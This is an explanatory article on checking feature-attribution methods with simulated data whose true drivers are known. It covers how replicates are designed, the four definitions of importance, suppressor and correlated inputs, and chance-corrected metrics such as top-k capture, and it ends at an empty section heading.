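# Testing feature-attribution methods on simulated data with known drivers: hit rate, top-k capture and separation margin

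## How does a test with planted inputs work?

A feature-attribution method gives each input of a predictive model an attribution score, a number for how much that input matters. This score is often called feature importance or variable importance. The model can be anything from a linear regression to a deep neural network, and the inputs can be columns of a table, pixels of an image or moments in a recording. Many such methods exist, they often give different scores for the same model, and on real data nobody knows the correct scores. Researchers therefore create planted data, which are simulated data in which they choose the inputs that affect the outcome. They mix these inputs with others that have no effect, and check whether a method gives the highest scores to the inputs that do.

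Some scores are local, meaning they concern a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu for one patient, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Other scores are global, with one number per input for the model's behaviour across a whole data set. An input can matter a great deal globally and not at all for a particular patient, or the other way round. A common way to compute global scores is to average the absolute values of the local scores over many predictions.

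### The methods under test

The same few families turn up in most of these tests.

- In a linear model, the fitted coefficient of an input can serve as its score. For a single prediction, the usual version multiplies the coefficient by the input's distance from its average.
- Tree impurity applies to models built from decision trees. Each split in a tree sorts cases into groups with more uniform outcomes, and an input's score is the total gain in uniformity from the splits on that input, averaged over the trees.
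- Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error after the analyst shuffles one input's values across cases.
- Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, is the rise in prediction error after the analyst removes the input and fits the model again without it.
- SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* by Lundberg and Lee (2017), is local. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and averages the change that each input brings over all possible orders. The averaging rule is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players.
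- SAGE, from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), applies the Shapley value to the model's predictive performance over the whole data set, and so gives global scores.
- Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), is a local method for neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and adds up along the way how strongly the output responds to each input.
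- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of one case, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model that gives the closest copies the most weight. The coefficients of the simple model are the scores.

### Why real data have no answer key

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who uses a public data set to predict the daily number of bicycle rentals. The data cover 731 days and 12 inputs, such as temperature, season and humidity. She fits a random forest (an average of many randomised decision trees), which explains 90% of the variance on test data. Permutation importance and LOCO agree on four of the six most important inputs but rank them differently. The analyst can work out from theory that the two methods define importance differently, but she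 cannot look up how much temperature really matters, because nobody knows the process that produced the rentals.

People have tried to get round this by checking scores against the model's own behaviour. One check deletes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the model's confidence falls. But confidence may fall simply because a picture with holes in it looks like nothing in the training data. Another check has people draw a box around the object in a photograph and measures how much of the attribution lands inside. But the surroundings can also inform the prediction. In one photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also picked out the leaf, and the network may well have used it. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical check that separated the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. *How to Evaluate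 and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps for image networks, goes further and calls the correct explanation on real data ill-defined, since a network may rely on shortcuts that no human would guess.

An analyst who simulates data writes the process that generates it, so she knows in advance which inputs matter. This is the reason for simulating, and Epifanio (2017) gives much the same reason in *Intervention in prediction measure*, a study of importance scores for random forests.

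### Where the idea comes from

The practice developed in statistics. Some of the simulation designs still in use come from the 1984 book on classification and regression trees by Leo Breiman and colleagues. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) draws on them, among others, for its eleven simulated settings. In the 2000s, random forests, which have built-in importance scores, spread to genetics, where researchers wanted to pick a few risk factors out of thousands of candidates. In *Stability of variable importance scores and rankings using statistical learning tools*, Nicodemus, Wang and Shugart (2007) used data that the organisers of a genetics workshop had simulated to resemble a genome-wide study of rheumatoid arthritis. They recorded where random forests, boosting (which adds up many small trees) and logic regression (which combines yes-or-no variables into rules) ranked ten planted variables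 among more than 2,600.

Researchers who explain neural networks began using planted inputs later. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released a library of simulated tables with adjustable correlation between the inputs, and acknowledged that the more realistic the data are, the less is known about their ground truth. *ChaosMining* (2024) extended planted tests to images and audio as well as mathematical functions, with a great deal of noise. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so that only the shape reveals the class. Researchers still share few tools for building these tests. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, offers a software package for time series because each study otherwise writes its own generator from scratch.

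### One replicate, step by step

A replicate is one full run of the simulation, with new data, a newly fitted model and new scores. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) tested whether tabular foundation models recover the importance of inputs as well as older kinds of model do. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that make predictions from a table of examples without further training. The study's design shows all the steps of a test with planted inputs. The smaller of its two set-ups has ten inputs.

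The researcher begins by choosing the inputs and their correlations. All ten inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each has a role:

- A driver is an input that enters the function generating the outcome. Some authors call it a signal or a relevant input.
- An irrelevant input is independent of the outcome and of every driver.
- A proxy does not enter the generating function but is correlated with a driver, so it usually carries some information about the outcome all the same.
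- A redundant pair consists of two drivers that enter the function only through their average. If they are strongly correlated, either can stand in for the other.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen plant a redundant pair of drivers (R and R′), a third driver S, a proxy P for S, and six irrelevant inputs. The correlation between R and R′, and between S and P, is 0, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on the scenario; all other correlations are zero. At a correlation of 0, P is a seventh irrelevant input. At 0.9 it is nearly a copy of S, and researchers disagree about whether a method should then give it any credit, which is a matter of definition. Each replicate assigns the roles to columns at random, so a method that tends to favour the first column gains no advantage.

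The generating function then produces the outcome, Y = f(X) + ε, where X is all the inputs and ε is random noise that no input can predict. In the linear version, f = (R + R′)/2 + S. A nonlinear version squares the average of R and R′ and applies a sine function to S. An interaction version multiplies the parts instead of adding them, f = S × (R + R′)/2. This case is much harder because no single input improves the prediction on its own.

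The difficulty of the task also depends on the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is usually defined as the variance of f(X) divided by the variance of ε. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen aim for a ratio of 4, so that noise makes up one fifth of the outcome's variance. In the linear version with a correlation of 0.5, the average of R and R′ has variance (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and S contributes another 1, so f(X) has variance 1.75. The noise therefore needs a variance of 1.75/4, or about 0.44. A yes-or-no outcome has no separate noise term, and its randomness comes from the probability of a "yes". In one of Epifanio's simulations, only one of the five inputs is a driver, and it moves that probability only from 0.4 to 0.6. A method can easily miss an effect of this size with 120 cases per data set.

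The computer now draws 200 or 1,000 training rows, depending on the scenario, and 2,000 new rows for evaluation. Every competing model gets the same training rows.

Once a model is fitted to the simulated data, a test of an attribution method can turn, unnoticed, into a test of the model. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which two of the five inputs were almost identical and had nothing to do with the outcome, but their fitted linear model still contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts of this term cancel as long as the inputs move together. When permutation importance shuffles one of the inputs, they no longer cancel, so the error rises and an irrelevant input receives a positive score. That score correctly describes the fitted model but not the simulated process. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato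 and Guidotti, 2026) accordingly distinguishes a ground truth about the data from a ground truth about the model.

A test can at least partly keep the model's mistakes out of the result. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of local methods on tables with 20 inputs, scores only the test cases that the network classified correctly, roughly 840 to 920 out of 1,000 depending on the data set. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) skip fitting a model where the attribution method allows it and use the generating function to make the predictions. This isolates the attribution method, but in practice people who need such a method don't have the generating function.

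Next the researcher calculates the scores, which often takes more computing than any other step. LOCO with ten inputs requires fitting each model eleven times, once with all the inputs and once with each input left out. SAGE took so much computing that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran it only in their ten-input set-up, not in the one with fifty. They left out tree impurity because it exists only for tree models and they wanted to apply the same methods to every model. With ten inputs, each method produces ten scores, which the researcher sorts from highest to lowest.

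Researchers then compare the sorted list with the planted drivers. There are three drivers here (R, R′ and S), so the simplest comparison counts how many of the three highest-scored inputs are drivers. Metrics that summarize such comparisons include the top-ranked hit rate, which is how often a driver comes first, and top-k capture, which is the share of the drivers that appear among the k highest scores. Some designs also provide the true size of each input's contribution. In the linear data of *AGOP-IxG*, an input's true local share is the absolute value of its planted weight times its distance from the average, divided by the sum of these absolute values over all the drivers. A method can then score lower for getting the proportions wrong even when it ranks the inputs correctly.

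Finally, the researcher repeats everything from the drawing of the data onwards, because a single data set may favor one method by chance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran 50 replicates in each of 48 scenarios. Other studies range from four replicates in *AGOP-IxG* and seven per sample size in *Null importance* to 100 in Epifanio's simulation. Repeated runs on the same data set are not replicates in this sense. Nicodemus and colleagues, for example, picked one of their 100 simulated data sets at random and ran each algorithm on it 500 times. This measures how much an algorithm's own randomness changes the rankings, which was their question, but any chance feature of that data set was present in all 500 runs.

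### An invented example

The scores in the following table are invented for illustration. Two models, A and B, were trained on the same planted data with ten inputs. X1 to X3 are drivers, X4 to X10 are irrelevant, and there are no proxies or redundant pairs. Each model has one global score per input, from a single replicate.

| Input | Role | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | driver | 50 | 0.30 |
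| X2 | driver | 30 | 0.28 |
| X3 | driver | 10 | 0.26 |
| X4 | irrelevant | 12 | 0.20 |
| X5 | irrelevant | 8 | 0.18 |
| X6 | irrelevant | 6 | 0.16 |
| X7 | irrelevant | 5 | 0.15 |
| X8 | irrelevant | 4 | 0.14 |
| X9 | irrelevant | 3 | 0.13 |
| X10 | irrelevant | 2 | 0.10 |

Model A's scores run from 2 to 50 and Model B's from 0.10 to 0.30. Ranges can easily differ like this when two kinds of model report importance in different units. Model A gives X1 and X2 by far its highest scores but ranks the irrelevant X4 above the driver X3. Model B ranks the three drivers highest, with X4 not far behind.

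## Which inputs count as true drivers?

In the invented example, the irrelevant input X4 scores higher than the driver X3 for Model A. The attribution method may have misdescribed Model A, or Model A may rely more on X4 than on X3, in which case the score accurately describes a flawed model. A researcher who checks the scores only against the planted drivers will count both cases as the same mistake.

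### Data truth and model truth

There are two possible answer keys. The data truth is the set of inputs that generate the outcome. The model truth is the set of inputs the fitted model uses to make its predictions.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the model truth in their tests. An input counts as a true driver if it influences the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. They measure the influence of a part S of a case x as f(x) − f(x without S), where f is the model's output. On real data this subtraction has the same weakness as deleting pixels, but in a simulation they can generate the same bird with and without its wings.

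Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe a similar choice within SHAP in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, so it needs a rule for what the model would predict while some of them are still hidden. The interventional rule fills in the hidden inputs with values drawn without regard to the revealed ones, while the observational rule uses values that usually occur together with the revealed ones.

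The choice between the interventional and observational rules can change attributions substantially. Suppose a model's prediction equals x₁ and the model ignores x₂. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. Under the interventional rule, x₁ receives the whole prediction of 1 and x₂ receives nothing. Under the observational rule, x₂ also receives credit, because knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected value of x₁ from 0 to 0.9. If x₂ is added first, it receives 0.9 and x₁ receives the remaining 0.1. If x₁ is added first, it receives the full 1. Averaging over both orders gives 0.55 to x₁ and 0.45 to x₂.

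*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which applies both rules to predictions from US census data, describes the interventional scores as true to the model and the observational ones as true to the data. Each rule has a drawback. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), a proposal for estimating importance without access to the model, points out that the interventional rule routinely queries the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. In the example above, the observational rule gave 0.45 to an input that the model never uses.

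Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the application. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* by de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024) gives the example of a bank's model that turns down an applicant because of a low credit score when the real reason for the risk is a low income. To advise applicants on how to get a loan, the bank needs to know which input its model used, in this case the credit score. A researcher looking for racial bias needs to know which inputs drive the outcome in the data. A model may not use race because address and medical history carry much the same information, and a faithful description of that model would then suggest that heavily biased data contain no bias.

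### When the model never learned the driver

A driver can score low simply because the model missed it. There may have been too few training rows, or the analyst may have fitted a straight line to an effect that rises and then falls. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write the total error of a score as

ψ − φ̂ = (ψ − φ) + (φ − φ̂)

Here ψ is the population importance, meaning the input's importance under the true data distribution, and φ̂ is the score the test produces. The intermediate quantity φ is the score the same fitted model would receive with unlimited evaluation data and exact computation. The first bracket is the model error and the second is the estimation error. A linear model that cannot represent a curved effect adds to the model error, and computing the scores more carefully will not correct this. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen report only the total error, which suits their purpose of comparing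 models but would not be enough to judge an attribution method.

The simplest remedy is to require the model to predict well before looking at any scores. This is easier with simulated data than with real data because the researcher knows how good the predictions could be. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, the best possible model explains 80% of the outcome's variance. A model that explains 78% can hardly have missed a strong driver that no other input can replace. If the model explains only 40%, low scores for some of the drivers would not be surprising.

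Even a model with the best possible predictions can give zero permutation importance to an input that helps generate the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which one input sets the average outcome and another affects only how widely outcomes scatter around that average. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average, so it does not use the second input, and that input's importance is zero.

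Correlated inputs can also lead a model to use an input that is not a true driver. De Marchi and colleagues consider two drivers and a third input that is a noisy version of their sum. The third input is more strongly correlated with the outcome than either driver is, so a boosting algorithm splits on it first. They argue that methods which alter an input's values and keep the model fixed will always assign importance to such a stand-in once the model uses it. If the analyst refits the model without the stand-in, as LOCO requires, the new model can use the two drivers instead and predict just as well.

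Many models can be equally accurate and still use different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with planted objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that gave the central objects a score of zero would have been correct for this network, but a test that treated all the planted objects as true drivers would have counted that score as an error.

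Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *XAI-Units*, using shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, about 95% of the attribution for a convolutional network (the classic type of image network) fell inside the shape. When certain shapes appeared mostly on certain backgrounds, only about half did. This second network had learned to use the background, but a high accuracy threshold would not have screened it out, because its test accuracy averaged 93%, against 86% for the first network, though accuracy varied a good deal between runs.

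### Networks with weights set by hand

Researchers can be certain of a network's mechanism if they set its weights by hand instead of training it. Zhang and colleagues did this for a network that identifies the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. The network checks every pixel against each target colour, counts the matches and compares the counts.

The colour check needs only ReLU, a standard operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For whole numbers x and i, the expression ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting this expression from the same expression for i − 1 gives 1 if x equals i and 0 otherwise, which detects one exact value. Three of these detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and ReLU(red match + green match + blue match − 2) is 1 if all three match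 and 0 otherwise.

One of the finished networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable to a small trained image network. By design, every pixel in a patch matters equally. Pixels of the named colour count in favour of the answer and pixels of rival colours count against it, so the ground truth also includes the sign of each pixel's contribution.

Zhang and colleagues score each heat map by its precision, the share of total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and its recall, how fully the attribution covers those pixels. They combine the two into an F1 score between 0 and 1, and a method fails if it scores below 0.5. A failure refutes the claim that the method works for networks of this kind in general, but a pass doesn't prove it, since the method might still fail on another network.

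Several methods passed or failed depending on a setting the user has to choose. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline, a common default, but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. LIME treats groups of neighbouring pixels as single inputs. It failed with one grouping algorithm and passed with two others, one by a wider margin. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when the researchers ignored signs.

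The network also let them examine the checks that people use on real images, such as deleting the highest-scored pixels. They added a component that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, and ranked the attribution methods by the known truth and by each check. Without the component, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion, the reverse procedure, which inserts the highest-scored pixels step by step. With the component, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02. Insertion was already a weak guide to which method was better, and the added component made it useless.

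Lee and colleagues built a larger collection modelled on unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for single functions. Most of their tabular data sets come with a hand-built network that shows one kind of behaviour. In one data set, a yes-or-no input cancels the effect of a numerical input. In another, it changes the numerical input's weight. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data, in five runs. For three of the data sets, the table gives the mean squared error between the scores and the expected scores, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained one. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both approximate Shapley values.

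| Method | Weighted sum | Changing weight | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.175 / 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.179 / 0.253 |

All four methods handle a plain weighted sum. On the data with changing weights, Integrated Gradients was perfectly accurate on the hand-built network and made errors only on the trained one, probably because the trained network had not learned the rule exactly. Without the hand-built network for comparison, these errors would have been attributed to the method. The two Shapley methods made about the same error on both networks. Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction among the inputs involved, so at least some of this error probably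 reflects a different way of dividing credit.

On the cancellation data, by contrast, Integrated Gradients did worse on the hand-built network than on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that cancellation pushes the gradients in the hand-built network to zero, whereas a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. A hand-built network can thus exaggerate a weakness that matters less in practice. Both teams concede that their networks don't fully represent trained ones, and Zhang and colleagues covered only image tasks and two standard kinds of network.

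Knowing the mechanism makes it easier to detect faulty software. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 on a data set where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to how Captum, a popular software library, applies a normalisation step. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero.

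### Four definitions of importance

A researcher who knows the whole process, or the whole model, still has to decide how much credit each input deserves. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish four kinds of population importance, defined below, and use all four in their simulation of tabular foundation models.

Three of them start from the predictive value v(S) of a set of inputs S. This is the reduction in expected squared error when the best possible predictor uses the inputs in S instead of always predicting the average. It equals the variance of the expected outcome given those inputs, v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]). For an input j:

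- Structural importance is 1 if the best predictor needs j, and 0 if some function of the other inputs always gives the same prediction.
- Marginal importance is the value of j on its own, v({j}).
- Conditional importance is what j adds once all the other inputs are there, v(all inputs) − v(all inputs except j).
- Shapley importance is the average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all orders in which the inputs can arrive, where S is the set that arrived before j. With p inputs, each set S has the weight |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!.

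In the example, the outcome is Y = ZW + noise, where Z and W are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A third input, Q, is a proxy for Z with the same mean and variance. It has correlation ρ with Z and is independent of W. The analyst observes Z, W and Q.

None of the three inputs helps predict Y on its own. If Z is 2, Y is on average 2W, but W is as likely to be positive as negative, so the best guess for Y is still 0. The same is true for W and Q, so v(Z) = v(W) = v(Q) = 0. Z and Q together don't help either, because W is still unknown. Z and W together recover the whole signal, which has a variance of 1. With W and Q, the best guess for Z is ρQ, so the best guess for Y is ρQW, which has a variance of ρ².

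An input's conditional importance is the drop in predictive value when that input is removed. Removing Z lowers the predictive value from 1 to ρ², so Z's conditional importance is 1 − ρ². Removing W lowers it from 1 to 0, so W's is 1. Removing Q doesn't change it, so Q's is 0.

Shapley importance averages what each input adds over the six possible orders of Q, W and Z. Q adds something only in the order W, Q, Z, where it adds ρ², so its importance is ρ²/6. The same calculation gives the values for Z and W. The numbers in brackets are for ρ = 0.9.

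| Input | Structural | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 0 | 1 − ρ² (0.19) | 1/2 − ρ²/3 (0.23) |
| W | 1 | 0 | 1 (1.00) | 1/2 + ρ²/6 (0.635) |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | ρ²/6 (0.135) |

A method can correctly measure the kind of importance it was built to measure and still do badly in a test where the researcher lists Z and W as the drivers. If the method measures marginal importance without error, all three inputs receive zero, their order is random, and the researcher concludes that the method doesn't work. If it measures Shapley importance, the proxy receives more than half as much credit as the driver Z, and the researcher may count this as an error too. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say explicitly that Shapley credit for a proxy is not an error.

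This does not depend on interactions either. In the linear version of their ten-input design, at a correlation of 0.9, the proxy P has a marginal importance of 0.81, although it does not enter the function. The conditional importance of the driver R is below 0.05 because R′ contains nearly the same information. If R and R′ were exact copies, even their structural importance would be zero, since the predictor could do without either one.

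Each attribution method should therefore be scored against the true drivers under its own definition of importance. LOCO estimates conditional importance, and SAGE estimates Shapley importance in the version that accounts for correlations between inputs. Comparing a model fitted on one input alone with a constant prediction gives that input's marginal importance. Structural importance has no separate score, so Yasenov and Adams-Cohen check whether the structurally important inputs rank first under each of the other three.

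The right definition of a true driver depends on the decision the analyst has to make. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. To learn which of them are associated with the disease, the doctor needs something like marginal importance. Conditional importance is more useful for deciding whether the clinic can stop measuring one of them without losing accuracy. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can serve both purposes.

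### Suppressor variables

Some inputs improve a prediction although they have no connection with the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

An analyst wants to recover the signal s from two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance independent of s. The solution is the linear model x₁ − x₂, with weights 1 and −1. The equal size of the weights suggests that both inputs matter equally, but x₂ contains only the disturbance. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it lets the model suppress noise in another input.

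Whether x₂ counts as important depends on which of the four definitions is used. If s and d are normally distributed with variance 1, x₁ alone explains half the variance of s, and both inputs together explain all of it. So x₂ has a marginal importance of 0, a conditional importance of 0.5 and a Shapley importance of 0.25. It also has structural importance, because the best predictor uses it. The usual label of driver does not resolve the question either, because in the designs described so far the inputs generate the outcome, whereas here the signal the analyst wants to predict helps generate x₁.

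*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which Shapley values can lead to a false conclusion. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In the paper's simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 fits a diabetic patient who ate nothing and a healthy patient who ate 100 units equally well. For a given reading, then, diabetes is less likely if the patient ate more carbohydrates, so Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative association with diabetes. Someone who took this at face value might conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

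One view is that suppressors should get no importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proposes that an input can be important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. It also warns that attribution methods do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, an input that influences both the outcome and another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that a high score for a protected attribute need not mean that the model bases its decisions on that attribute in the ordinary sense, because the model may only be using it to remove related variation from another input.

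Those who choose the model truth must give x₂ credit, because the prediction falls by 1 if x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want an explanation to report whatever influences the prediction. There is also a practical reason to credit x₂, independent of the model truth: someone who stopped measuring it because it was "unimportant" would lose half of the explained variance.

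Requiring a statistical association can also exclude inputs that determine the outcome. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and an outcome that is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, although together they determine it completely. A rule applied to one input at a time excludes these two drivers along with the suppressors. Martin and Haufe, who share the worry about suppressors, accept that measuring importance one input at a time is not enough.

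Their own solution changes how Shapley values treat the other inputs. They ask what would follow if someone set the glucose reading to that value from outside, rather than observed it. A glucose level set from outside contains no information about diabetes, so the breakfast no longer affects how likely diabetes is, and carbohydrates receive no credit. The method requires knowing which variables cause which. Whoever builds a simulation knows this, but an analyst with real data often doesn't.

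In tests on simulated data, it seems best to give suppressors their own category. Listing them as irrelevant penalizes a method for describing the model correctly, while counting them as drivers rewards scores that would mislead a doctor.

### Drivers that are nearly identical

Sometimes two drivers are so alike that nothing in the data favours one over the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. They use these words in a particular sense:

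- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of inputs, with no ties.

The proof rests on one assumption, called the Rashomon property. For any two inputs in a correlated group, some model must give the first a higher score than the second, and another model must do the reverse.

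Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful, and take two inputs j and k from the same group. Since the ranking is complete, it places one of them higher, say j. Since it is stable, it places j higher for every model. But by assumption k has the higher score in some model, and a faithful ranking must place k higher for that model, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer.

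The paper calls its proof deliberately simple, and its conclusion is indeed close to its assumption, so the result is interesting only to the extent that the assumption is realistic. The paper argues for the assumption on the grounds that if two inputs play identical roles, an analyst can swap them in any fitted model and get a second model that predicts equally well, with the two scores exchanged. A training procedure that involves chance and has no built-in preference is equally likely to produce either model, so either input is equally likely to rank above the other.

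One simulation used 2,000 cases with 20 inputs in four groups of five. Boosted trees were trained with 50 random seeds at each of six correlation levels, and the inputs were ranked by their SHAP values. At a correlation of 0.9 within the groups, two inputs from the same group swapped order in the ranking in 48% of the comparisons between models, compared with under 2% for inputs from different groups.

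The 48% probably overstates the effect of training alone, because each seed also changed how the data was divided into training and test sets. Caraker and colleagues examined this with real breast cancer data, where 162 of 435 pairs of inputs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. When they kept the training and test data fixed, the number fell to 102. When they also turned off the algorithm's random sampling, all 50 models gave the same ranking. Being reproducible did not make that ranking better founded, since slightly different data could have reversed it.

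Which of two highly correlated inputs ranks higher is a coin toss only if they are also about equally important. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons. In simulated credit data, income and credit score had the same correlation but never changed places, because one was clearly more important to the models.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many models and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. Doing so gives up completeness. The answer key for a planted-data test can take much the same approach. It should require R and R′ to rank above the irrelevant inputs without specifying which of the two comes first.

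Some models may not divide credit evenly among highly correlated inputs. The lasso, a linear model that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, tends to keep one member of a highly correlated group and drop the others, so one of two equally good drivers may get a score of zero. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured input should receive 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as its near-copy, where ρ is the correlation between them. That is about five times as many at a correlation of 0.9, but in their experiments the ratio was only between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Random forests should divide the splits almost evenly if there are enough trees, because each tree is trained separately rather than on the errors left by earlier trees.

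## What do the top-ranked hit rate and top-k capture measure?

Once a researcher has decided which inputs count as drivers, comparing them with a sorted list of scores is mostly counting. There are several ways to count, and they can give different results for the same list.

### Three ways of counting

Suppose r of the p inputs are drivers, and the researcher looks at the k inputs with the highest scores. Let c be the number of drivers among those k.

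- The top-ranked hit rate is the share of replicates in which the highest-scored input is a driver.
- Top-k capture is c/r, averaged over replicates.
- Full capture is the share of replicates in which c = r, so that every driver is among the top k. This is possible only if k is at least r.

In the invented example, Model A ranks the inputs in the order X1, X2, X4, X3 and so on, while Model B ranks the three drivers, X1, X2 and X3, first.

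| | Hit | Capture, k = 2 | Capture, k = 3 | Capture, k = 4 | All drivers in top 3 | All drivers in top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | yes | yes |

Both models score a hit, and only the cutoff k = 3 separates them.

Many papers report capture under another name. Recall, c/r, is the same as capture. Precision, c/k, is the share of the listed inputs that are drivers. The F1 score combines the two as 2c/(k + r). If k = r, all three equal c/r. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen choose k this way, so their F1 score for a replicate is its capture. With other cutoffs, the three can differ. In the example, a list of all ten inputs has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.3 and an F1 score of 0.46.

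The right cutoff, k, depends on the definition of importance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen set k to the number of inputs whose true importance is above zero. In the linear version of their ten-input design, the drivers R, R′ and S have positive conditional importance, so k is 3 for conditional importance. If the proxy P is correlated with S, it also has positive marginal importance, so k is 4 for marginal importance.

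### What guessing would score

If all orders of the p inputs are equally likely and r of the inputs are drivers, the top-ranked input is a driver with probability r/p. This is the chance level of the hit rate. Each driver lands in the top k with probability k/p, so the chance level of capture is k/p, however many drivers there are.

For full capture, let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are C(p, k) possible top-k lists. A list that contains all r drivers has k − r places left, to be filled from the p − r other inputs. The chance level is

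C(p − r, k − r) / C(p, k)

With ten inputs and three drivers, guessing gives a hit rate of 0.30 and, at k = 3, a capture of 0.30. It captures all three drivers in 1 of 120 replicates at k = 3 and in 1 of 12 at k = 5.

These are averages, and a single guess can do much better by chance. At k = 3, guessing finds at least two of the three drivers about 18% of the time (22 in 120). Model A's result from one replicate is therefore weak evidence that its scores are any good.

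A simple correction puts the chance level at 0 and a perfect result at 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Model A's capture of 2/3 becomes (2/3 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.52, while Model B's stays at 1. A negative value means the result was worse than guessing.

The correction matters when comparing scores across different designs. It never changes which of two models did better on the same design, since both have the same chance level. Suppose a method captures 60% of three drivers at k = 3, once among ten inputs and once among fifty. Both raw scores are 0.60, but the corrected scores are 0.43 and 0.57, because finding three drivers among fifty inputs is harder.

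If k is less than r, the highest possible capture is k/r. In the example, a list of two inputs cannot contain all three drivers, so the maximum is 2/3. Both models reach this maximum but score only 0.58 under the formula. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with k/r raises their score to 1.

### A published classification without chance levels

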